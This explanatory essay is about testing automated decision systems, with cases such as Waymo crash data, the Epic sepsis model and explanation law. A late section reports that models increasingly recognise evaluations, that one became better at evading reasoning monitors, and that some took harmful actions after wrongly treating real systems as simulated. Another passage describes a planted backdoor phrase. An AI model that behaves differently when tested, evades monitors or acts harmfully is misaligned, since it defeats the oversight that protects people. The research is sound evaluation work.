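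The fair comparison depends on the question. If the office wants to know whether claimants will be better off, it should compare the system with the decisions they get now, including those made by tired officials and those corrected on appeal. If it wants to know whether the system meets a legal standard, it should compare the system with the person the standard describes. For British driving, that is a "careful and competent" driver, and a system could easily beat the average driver and still fall short.

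The human error rate also determines how large the test has to be. Officials make mistakes often enough that a few hundred files are informative, but drivers kill someone so rarely that comparing deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Counting miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving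 alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven about that far. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) said in a June blog post that its fleet covers over 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July. It drove nearly all of those miles while already operating as a taxi service, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion.

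Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same five areas. The next table shows the results up to June 2026. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals apply the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, to Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as known.

| Type of crash | Average human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
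|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it rests on only three events, but even its lower end is a large difference.

The results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than average drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, average drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence. Zero is weaker evidence in Atlanta, where average drivers would have had about two and would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

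The most useful independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. IIHS researchers took reports that Waymo and other companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial events, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same cities. Allowing for counting error alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

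The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report. But if they had wrongly left out half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the reduction would still be 36%. Results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with the company's.

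Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. IIHS checked the crashes but had to take the mileage from Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage to the government, and other operators have not released enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates.

#### Changing software

Waymo pools the miles driven by every software version it has used without a human driver. It says that this is normal practice in vehicle safety research and that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Both points are true, but passengers ride in the current version, and the pooled figures don't measure its safety separately.

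A single version's record can show more about common crashes than about rare ones. Waymo used one release from August 2025 widely for about eight weeks, when its fleet drove some two million miles a week. Over 16 million miles, average human drivers would have about 60 crashes with injuries but only three or four with serious injuries. A record of that length could reveal whether injuries in general had become much more common. Even if it included no serious crashes, it could barely show that they were rarer than among human drivers. The long record across versions is better evidence about Waymo's method of building and checking releases. That evidence is relevant to the next release only if the company keeps to the same method.

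#### The choice of benchmark

Waymo compares its crash record with that of the average driver, a group that includes people who are drunk or distracted. In simulations, it also compares its software with an imaginary driver who is sober and watching the hazard. It can't calculate a real crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. But to match Waymo's record, they would need to have less than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes. That seems unlikely, since other people run into careful drivers too.

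Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, but without this correction its 82% reduction would still be 74%. It also weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and the comparison excludes motorways. None of its five areas gets much snow, so the results provide very little evidence about driving in snow.

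#### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If the fleet's record contained one death, that would not be enough to show that it was safer, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none about 20% of the time. The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but this is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

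### Stopped school buses

A low crash rate does not show that a car obeys a particular law. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. Following this rule requires much less judgement than driving carefully, yet Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it during the same period in which their crash record was excellent.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of the incident from a media report and considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely, given how far the fleet was driving. In *School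 Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka, 2025) told Waymo by email that the Austin school district had documented 19 more such incidents by late November.

The cause was a flaw in one software release. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a long-standing feature kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so these violations had added nothing to its crash count.

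Waymo installed a correction on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall in December, but the incidents continued. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall.

The immediate cause of one of the later incidents was different: a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the software alone would have missed this error, because the driving system as Waymo operates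 it includes its remote assistants.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a benchmark based on human drivers on that street would have been fairly easy to meet. A comparison with human drivers could show whether Waymo makes getting off a school bus safer or more dangerous, but it would not make the violations lawful.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted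 Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

The cars committed 19 violations, but the recall report does not state how many stopped school buses they met. They broke the law about 1% of the time if they met 2,000, and nearly 10% of the time if they met 200. Millions of miles driven on streets without a school bus do not help determine this rate.

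Two other recalls concerned similarly specific situations. In May 2026 NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In June NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another, of 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed.

Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to show that its current software passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. It could count encounters on the road or stage them on a track and in simulation. If it staged them, it would have to vary the streets, weather, buses and children, because 3,000 repetitions of one scene would count as far fewer than 3,000 independent cases.

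## When working conditions differ from the test

The rule of three applies only if the cases the system handles in use come from the same source as the test cases. Next year's claimants may differ from those in last year's files.

### Three kinds of shift

The simplest change is that different people apply. Suppose a factory closes and several hundred of its older workers start claiming benefit. They miss more appointments because of hospital visits than earlier claimants did. Each letter should still get the same answer as it would have last year, but the office receives a different mix of letters. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) defines it as a change in which the probability of each answer, given the facts on file, stays constant.

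The share of valid excuses can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose 1,000 claimants miss an appointment and 300 of them have good cause. One in five of those 300 writes only "I was in bed with a temperature", and so does one in ten of the other 700. The office receives 60 such letters from people with good cause and 70 from people without. The writer of such a letter therefore has good cause 46% of the time, so on the balance of probabilities the office refuses the claimant. Then the ministry doubles the penalty, and 400 of the 700 start turning up. The remaining 300 without good cause send 30 of these letters, while people with good cause still send 60. The writer now has good cause 67% of the time, so the office should accept the excuse, even though the legal standard and the wording of the letter are the same.

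Finally, the law can change. Lawyers disagreed about the claimant who was at a job interview. If a tribunal rules that a job interview is always good cause, every past refusal in such a case becomes a wrong reference answer, even though the letters look the same as before.

The office cannot tell from incoming letters alone which kind of shift has happened. When the penalty doubled, letters about a temperature rose from 13% of all letters (130 of 1,000) to 15% (90 of 600). A system that refused them all would be wrong about 67% of them after that change. A change in who applies could produce the same rise, but the system would then be wrong about only 46%, because the share of these letters with good cause would not have changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that if researchers have only old cases with answers and new cases without them,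 any method that estimates the error rate correctly under covariate shift will get it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Somebody has to find out why the letters changed, or get reference answers for some of the new ones.

### Correcting for a change of mix

Suppose the system decides 99% of common cases correctly but only 80% of rare ones, such as explanations that an interpreter wrote down. If rare cases make up 5% of the test, the system's accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%. If they make up 30% of cases in use, its accuracy is 0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 80% = 93.3%. Its error rate more than triples, although it is no worse at either type of case. Over 6,000 decisions a year, it would make 402 errors instead of 117.

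The office can correct for this by reweighting the test cases. Each case's weight is its type's share of cases in use divided by that type's share of the test. The weight is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for rare cases and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for common ones. In a test of 2,000 files, the system would make 20 errors on 100 rare files and 19 on 1,900 common ones. The weighted total is 20 × 6 + 19 × 0.74 = 134 errors, or 6.7% of 2,000, which is the error rate in use. In general, the weight is *w*(*x*) = *p*<sub>use</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the facts on file.

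Reweighting works only if the same facts still deserve the same answer, so it cannot correct for a change in the law. It also requires overlap, which means that every type of case that arises in use must appear in the test. If no test file concerns a video appointment, the formula divides by zero, and good results on other files do not show how the system handles video appointments. The office must also be able to recognise the types that matter. If its files do not record whether an interpreter was involved, it cannot calculate weights that depend on that fact.

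Even when the conditions hold, the corrected figure is less certain than a reader might expect from the size of the test, because it depends heavily on the 100 rare files. With 20 errors in those 100, the true error rate on rare cases could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, which puts the overall rate in use between about 4.5% and 9.5%.

### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a system can do in a new setting. Let *H* be the set of models the developers could have produced, for example by setting the program's parameters differently. For any model *h* in this set,

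error in use(*h*) ≤ test error(*h*) + *D* + λ.

The test error here means the model's true error rate on cases like those in the test. A test estimates that rate from a limited sample, so a real calculation also needs to allow for sampling error.

*D* is a distance between the two sets of cases. Any two models in *H* disagree on some share of the test cases and some share of the new ones, and *D* is the largest difference between those shares for any pair of models. The office can estimate *D* without knowing any correct answers, because the calculation only compares the models' outputs with each other. Finding the exact pair with the largest difference usually takes too much computation, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate *D* by training a classifier to tell test cases from new ones. If the classifier does little better than chance, the two sets are close.

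The last term, λ (lambda), measures how well a single model can fit both settings. Each model in *H* has a total error, which is its error rate on the test cases plus its error rate on the new ones. λ is the smallest such total, and *h*\* is the model that achieves it.

The proof starts from the fact that whenever *h* gets a new case wrong, either *h*\* gets it wrong too or the two models disagree. So the error rate of *h* in use is at most that of *h*\* in use plus the rate at which the two models disagree in use. That disagreement rate is at most *D* higher than it is on the test cases. The models can disagree on a test case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the test is at most the sum of their test error rates. The error rate of *h* in use is therefore at most its test error rate plus *D* plus λ, where λ is the sum of *h*\*'s error rates on the test and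 in use.

If the test error is 2%, *D* is 3% and λ is 1%, the system will be wrong in at most 6% of cases in use. The office can estimate the test error and *D* from what it already has. But λ includes an error rate in the new setting, which nobody can calculate without reference answers from that setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable".

Suppose the job interview cases make up 5% of all files. The incoming letters look the same whether or not the tribunal has ruled, so *D* is zero. Without a ruling, one model could be right in both settings, and λ could be close to zero. If the ruling reverses the answer in these cases, every model must get each of them wrong under either the old law or the new one, so λ is at least 5%. The office couldn't tell which situation it was in from the test score and the new letters, because they would be the same in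 both. If a new law reversed every answer, a system with a perfect test score would be wrong every time, and *D* would still be zero.

Test data alone therefore never guarantee performance elsewhere. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a version of the limit without λ, but it includes the difference between the correct answers in the two settings, which raises the same problem. The office has to supply either new reference answers or a reason to believe that the old ones still hold. Its lawyers can look for such a reason in tribunals' published rulings when the concern is a change in the law, but nobody announces a change in how honestly claimants write.

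The limit can also be too loose to be useful. If *H* contains every version of a large neural network, it may well include two that agree on nearly all the old files and disagree on nearly all the new ones. *D* would then be close to 100%. The office would learn more from 300 new files with reliable answers, because the rule of three applies to those directly.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

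Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis.

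Much of the drop came from a problem of construct validity, as well as the change of hospital, because Epic and the Michigan team used different reference answers for who had sepsis and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician acted. The model had partly learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh thinks Epic's definition had little clinical value, but he does not think its analysis was wrong.

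Results from other hospitals show that the setting also mattered. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

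Epic released a second version in 2022, with a more flexible type of model that each health system can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. It did better at every one than the original, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four. The table shows the new version's results, with the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

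| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This is an improvement, but the sites still differ a lot even though all four had tuned the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's alert level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of specialist referral hospitals, where patients are sicker and sepsis more often begins during the stay. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score then. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

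As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Remedies and where they break

#### Narrow operating conditions

The office can limit its system to the operating conditions it has tested, meaning the places, people, tasks and circumstances for which it approves the system. For example, it might approve the system only for written explanations, in English, for missed in-person appointments, under the law as it stood on a given date. Mukundan and colleagues recommend this kind of limit for the software that finds eye disease, saying that hospitals should rely on it only for the task the evidence supports. A dated condition deals well with a change in the law, provided somebody switches the system off when the tribunal rules.

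A condition helps only if somebody can check it. An official can see that a letter is in English, but not that the share of valid excuses has risen since last year. A system that keeps learning in use, as some weapons might, could also start to perform differently than it did in the test, even within its stated conditions. The conditions also exclude people, so claimants who need an interpreter would have to wait for an official while others got an answer the same day.

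#### Declining to decide

The system could instead check how closely each new file resembles those in the test, and decline unfamiliar ones, leaving them to an official. Suppose rare cases make up 30% of files, and the system declines 80% of them and 5% of the common ones. If its accuracy on each type stays the same among the files it keeps, its error rate falls from 6.7% to 2.6%. Officials then have to decide 27.5% of all files, or 1,650 a year. An office should therefore publish the share of cases its system declines along with its error rate, since a system can reach almost any error rate by declining enough cases.

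Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can give identical outputs throughout a test and behave very differently afterwards. Their proof uses a feature that never occurs in the test. Suppose the office's new form has a box for video appointments. One model ignores the box and the other refuses everyone who ticks it, but no old file contains a tick, so both models get the same test scores. The proof doesn't show that real models often contain such a flaw. A check for unfamiliar files could still catch the ticked box before the system refused anyone. In the researchers' experiments, the error rate fell by 28% when a monitor that used only new inputs, without answers, selected which cases to decline.

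The check fails when a case looks familiar but needs a new answer. After the tribunal's ruling, a letter about a job interview would still resemble hundreds of old ones, so the system would confidently refuse it. The check can also be wasteful, because some unusual letters are easy to decide. An example is a letter from a claimant who missed her appointment when a circus elephant blocked her street.

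#### Local trials

An office in another town could run the system on its own incoming files for a few months while officials went on making the decisions, and have a panel judge a sample of the files. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the sepsis model locally, and their results strongly support this. But the work grows with the number of sites. If 50 benefits offices each needed 300 files with reliable answers, the panels would have to judge 15,000. A trial held in spring would also miss winter conditions such as snow and Christmas travel.

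A trial can also change what it measures if staff see the outputs. In the sepsis study, the alerts may have prompted clinicians to order more antibiotics and cultures. The researchers' definition of sepsis depended on those orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests any effect was small. Running the model without showing staff its alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals already relied on them.

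#### Continued monitoring

Monitoring can catch changes that nobody foresaw, which limits the harm they do but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the office decides 500 cases a month, and a panel judges a random 100 of them without seeing the system's answers. The office investigates if the panel finds six or more errors. At the original error rate of 1.95%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1.4% of months. If the rate rose to 6.7%, the office would have about a two in three chance of detecting the problem in the first month. By then the system would have made about 34 wrong decisions instead of the usual 10.

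Without the panel, the office might learn very little. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that the correct answers needed to check a system in use may arrive late or never, as when a refused claimant does not appeal. Incoming files can show a change in the mix of cases much sooner, but not a change in the law.

If monitoring reveals a fault, the office has to repair the system and test it again. Regulators of medical AI can approve some changes, and the tests for them, in advance through a change control plan.

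### When a model recognises the test

Being tested can itself change behaviour. Many learner drivers check their mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. A language model might detect that it is being tested because every file is a year old, every claimant is called "Claimant A" and nobody ever replies to its questions. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters if the model then behaves differently.

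Suppose a model classifies 80% of the files in a test as test files and gets 1% of them wrong, but gets 10% wrong among the files it classifies as real. Its error rate on the test is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. In use, where it classifies every file as real, its error rate is 10%. If the office knew which test files the model had classified as real, it could reweight the results to estimate the error rate in use. If the model classified none of them as real, reweighting would be impossible.

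Recognising a test probably affects a model's conduct more than its ability. It may make the model try harder, but it cannot give the model legal knowledge it lacks. It could easily affect whether the model asks for a missing document or follows an instruction to leave a decision to an official.

Recent models recognise tests more often. The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning, so it may have recognised tests more often than the written record shows. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). OpenAI's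 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The trend continued in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good test behaviour weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though neither shows that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it. They also weaken the most obvious check, reading the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test.

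Models can also mistake real conditions for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic described security exercises in which its models had been told they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to real systems. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and some took harmful actions. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. None of those tests had included an exercise that gave mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

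Anthropic then recreated one of the situations. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems, and it considers building representative tests of this kind an unsolved research problem.

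The benefits office has an easier task, because it can test its system on real letters as they arrive. If officials still make every decision and the system's answers go only to the panel, the letters contain no clue that this is a test. An agent that writes to claimants and stops payments is harder to test this way, because the office would have to either let it act on real people or invent their replies, and an invented reply might reveal the test.

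## Whether the system's reasons must be known

The tests described so far compare a system's answers with reference answers, but under some laws, how the decision-maker reached the answer also matters. Suppose a claimant skips his appointment to go fishing, and the benefits office's system refuses his claim. Any official would have refused it too, but the system did so because of his postcode, which belongs to a district where officials used to refuse nearly everybody. The decision may be unlawful even though the answer is correct.

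### Laws that demand reasons

Under English administrative law, officials must consider the facts that the law makes relevant and disregard those it makes irrelevant. In the Wednesbury case of 1947, Lord Greene illustrated this with a teacher dismissed because she has red hair. Even if the school had a good ground for dismissing her, its decision would be unlawful if it acted on her hair colour instead. A claimant's postcode is similarly irrelevant to whether the claimant had good cause.

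Colin would gain little from this. English courts normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake. A claimant would usually appeal to a tribunal anyway, which would decide the case afresh. His neighbour has more at stake, because she has the same postcode and missed her appointment when her son broke his arm.

American courts generally require an agency to defend a decision with the reasons it gave at the time, and do not let it substitute a better reason later. This makes it hard to rely on any explanation that a second program writes after the system has decided.

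European Union law gives people a right to an explanation when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk in an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

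An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that the firm should disclose the facts it had used, the value it had given to each and its formula. She also thought it should list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to something simpler, an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the decision. The owner of a complex system must still explain it, but neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

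The Court added that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the facts about her had been different. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

An explanation therefore has to be both simple and true, which is hard. "Equal weighting" was simple, but it did not explain why a woman with very good credit could not get a €10 phone contract.

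### Whether accuracy is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples like this to argue that medical AI needs careful testing more than it needs explanations. Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, but in a controlled trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

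Mukundan and colleagues, who otherwise demand a lot of evidence, accept that a randomised trial can show that a system improves an outcome even if no one can fully explain how it works. The benefits office could run such a trial by randomly assigning files to officials working alone or officials working with the system, then having a panel count the wrong decisions in each group.

This argument is strong where the law requires only a good result, and Britain's decision to leave explainability out of its driving principles is consistent with it. It is weaker for the good cause standard, because counting wrong refusals, unlike counting deaths, requires a legal judgement. If a decision can be legally wrong because of its reasons, a trial that measures only outcomes leaves part of the standard untested. Mukundan and colleagues also point out that a trial supports only the arrangement it tested.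 If officials corrected the system's mistakes during the trial, the trial's success would not show that the system could work alone.

Also in 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can read. A readable model for judging good cause might be a score sheet. A claimant would get three points for a hospital letter, two for a sick child and one for phoning ahead, and would lose two for another missed appointment that year. The claimant would need two points to succeed. Anyone who read the sheet could see that postcode was not one of the factors.

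Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model with a simpler one because the two must differ somewhere, or the simpler one could replace the original. If they agree on 90% of files and the office decides 6,000 files a year, 600 claimants a year will get an explanation that points to the opposite decision. Rudin also argues that when data come in meaningful columns, readable models often perform about as well as opaque ones.

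Before the score sheet could be used on letters to a benefits office, something would have to turn "they'd taken Dad in, I was up there all night" into "hospital: yes", and that would probably be a language model. The opaque step would be smaller, but it would remain. This would still be a real improvement, because the office could send the claimant its list of facts and she could correct it. The larger problem is that the score sheet would turn the standard back into a rule, so Ada, who forgot her interview in a dreadful week, would score zero.

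Suppose the score sheet gets 4% of files wrong, or 240 a year, and an opaque system gets 2% wrong, or 120 a year. If claimants could use the sheet to get half of its mistakes corrected, and nobody could get the opaque system's mistakes corrected, each would leave 120 wrong decisions a year. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many more errors people catch when they can read the model, which the office could measure.

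Another argument for opaque systems is that nobody can read an official's brain either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Sympathy may similarly sway judges who don't mention it in their reasons. Courts still accept human reasons, so it can seem unfair to demand more of software that may well be more accurate.

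Courts have some checks on human reasons, though. A lawyer can question an official, and an official who has to write down a lawful reason will sometimes notice that she doesn't have one. More importantly, software can be tested in ways that people can't. Nobody can show an official Colin's file, wipe her memory, and show it to her again with a different postcode. The office could run that test on its system 300 times in a morning. Asking for the test is not a double standard, because it is so easy to run on software.

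### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose officials accepted 20% of excuses from the north of the town and 40% from the south. Northern claimants may have had good cause half as often as southern ones, or officials in the north may have recognised only half of the good excuses.

A system could match the old decisions equally well whether it had learned to apply the legal standard or to mark northern claimants down. We therefore cannot tell from its accuracy which it learned. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability.

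Inspecting the system's internal workings would not show which account is right. Its developers might find the exact number that lowers northern scores, but that number would be the same under both accounts. Mukundan and colleagues compare this to an epidemic, in which the same case count can come from many infections that doctors mostly miss or from few infections that they mostly detect. A model could forecast the next count very well even if nobody knew how many people were infected. Only new evidence about the claimants could show which account is right.

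#### Can tests of predictions replace tests of explanations?

Looking inside a system is more promising for finding out what the system does than for finding out what is true of a claimant. Shakhovska and colleagues claim that certifying a system's predictions can never replace certifying its explanations. They base this on their proof about two models that differ only on an input absent from the test, such as the box for video appointments. A detector given only the test outputs could do no better than guess which model it had. The researchers conclude that finding the flaw requires evidence about how the model works inside.

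The proof is correct, but it covers only testers who use cases without altering them. A tester who ticks the box on an old file will see the two models give different answers, without having to examine how either works. However, the tester has to think of trying the box, and other triggers could be harder to find. For example, there are a trillion possible three-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000.

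The researchers' experiments show that inspection works better on some models than on others. In one, they trained a simple model to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most, and planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the popular examples. At 80%, adding the cue to other messages raised the share the model classified as popular from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on a matching test rose from 73% to 89%, because the cue had made the task easier. Anyone relying on accuracy would have thought the model was improving. But the researchers could measure how far the weights the model gave to different pieces of text had shifted towards the cue.

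They also planted a phrase in the training data of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When a fifth of the examples in one class contained the phrase, adding it to a message fooled the model 99% of the time. Neither tests of the model nor the researchers' check of its explanations revealed this, because both used ordinary messages. Certifying explanations on the usual cases can miss a flaw like this, so an evaluation also needs to try unusual ones.

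### What each tool can show

#### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides a system's score among the parts of a file. Suppose the system gives Maria, whose father went to hospital by ambulance, a score of 90 for good cause. If the developers remove the mention of the hospital from her letter but keep the letter the same length, the score falls to 40. If they shorten the letter but keep the mention, it falls to 50. If they remove the mention and shorten the letter, it falls to 20.

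The hospital adds 30 points to a short letter and 50 to a long one, which averages 40. Length adds 20 points without the hospital and 40 with it, which averages 30. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 20 to 90. This calculation is the Shapley method, which handles more features by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which the developers could add them.

An attribution of thirty points to length would be a good reason to investigate, but the figure depends on what the developers substitute for the missing feature and on which method they choose. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, warn that an organisation can choose its method afterwards to make its system look less biased. Attributions can also vary widely from one training run to another, as they did for Shakhovska and colleagues' language model.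 The office could use attributions to decide which features to test, but should be reluctant to offer them to a court as proof.

#### Altered-input tests

In an altered-input test, the office changes one thing in a file and runs the system again. If it changes only the postcode in 300 randomly chosen files and no decision changes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of files in which that change would alter the decision.

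Language models sometimes give different answers to the same file, so the office should also run some files twice without changing them. If 3% of decisions change on a second run and 3% change with a new postcode, the postcode probably makes little difference. If 9% change with a new postcode instead, and nearly all the northern postcodes make the result worse, the system is probably using the postcode.

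The altered file also has to be consistent. If a letter complains about the number 12 bus and the new postcode belongs to a village without buses, the system may react to the contradiction rather than to the postcode. The bus number may also reveal the original district after the postcode is changed, so the tester should try changing both.

Kareem and Çeliktaş show how much depends on the tester's assumptions. They simulated 10,000 loan applicants, using summary statistics from Palestinian credit data, and built discrimination against women into the lending decisions. They then trained a model on these decisions. They calculated that the model's decision would change for 43% of applicants if their sex changed while the factors that the lender had declared acceptable, such as existing debt, stayed the same.

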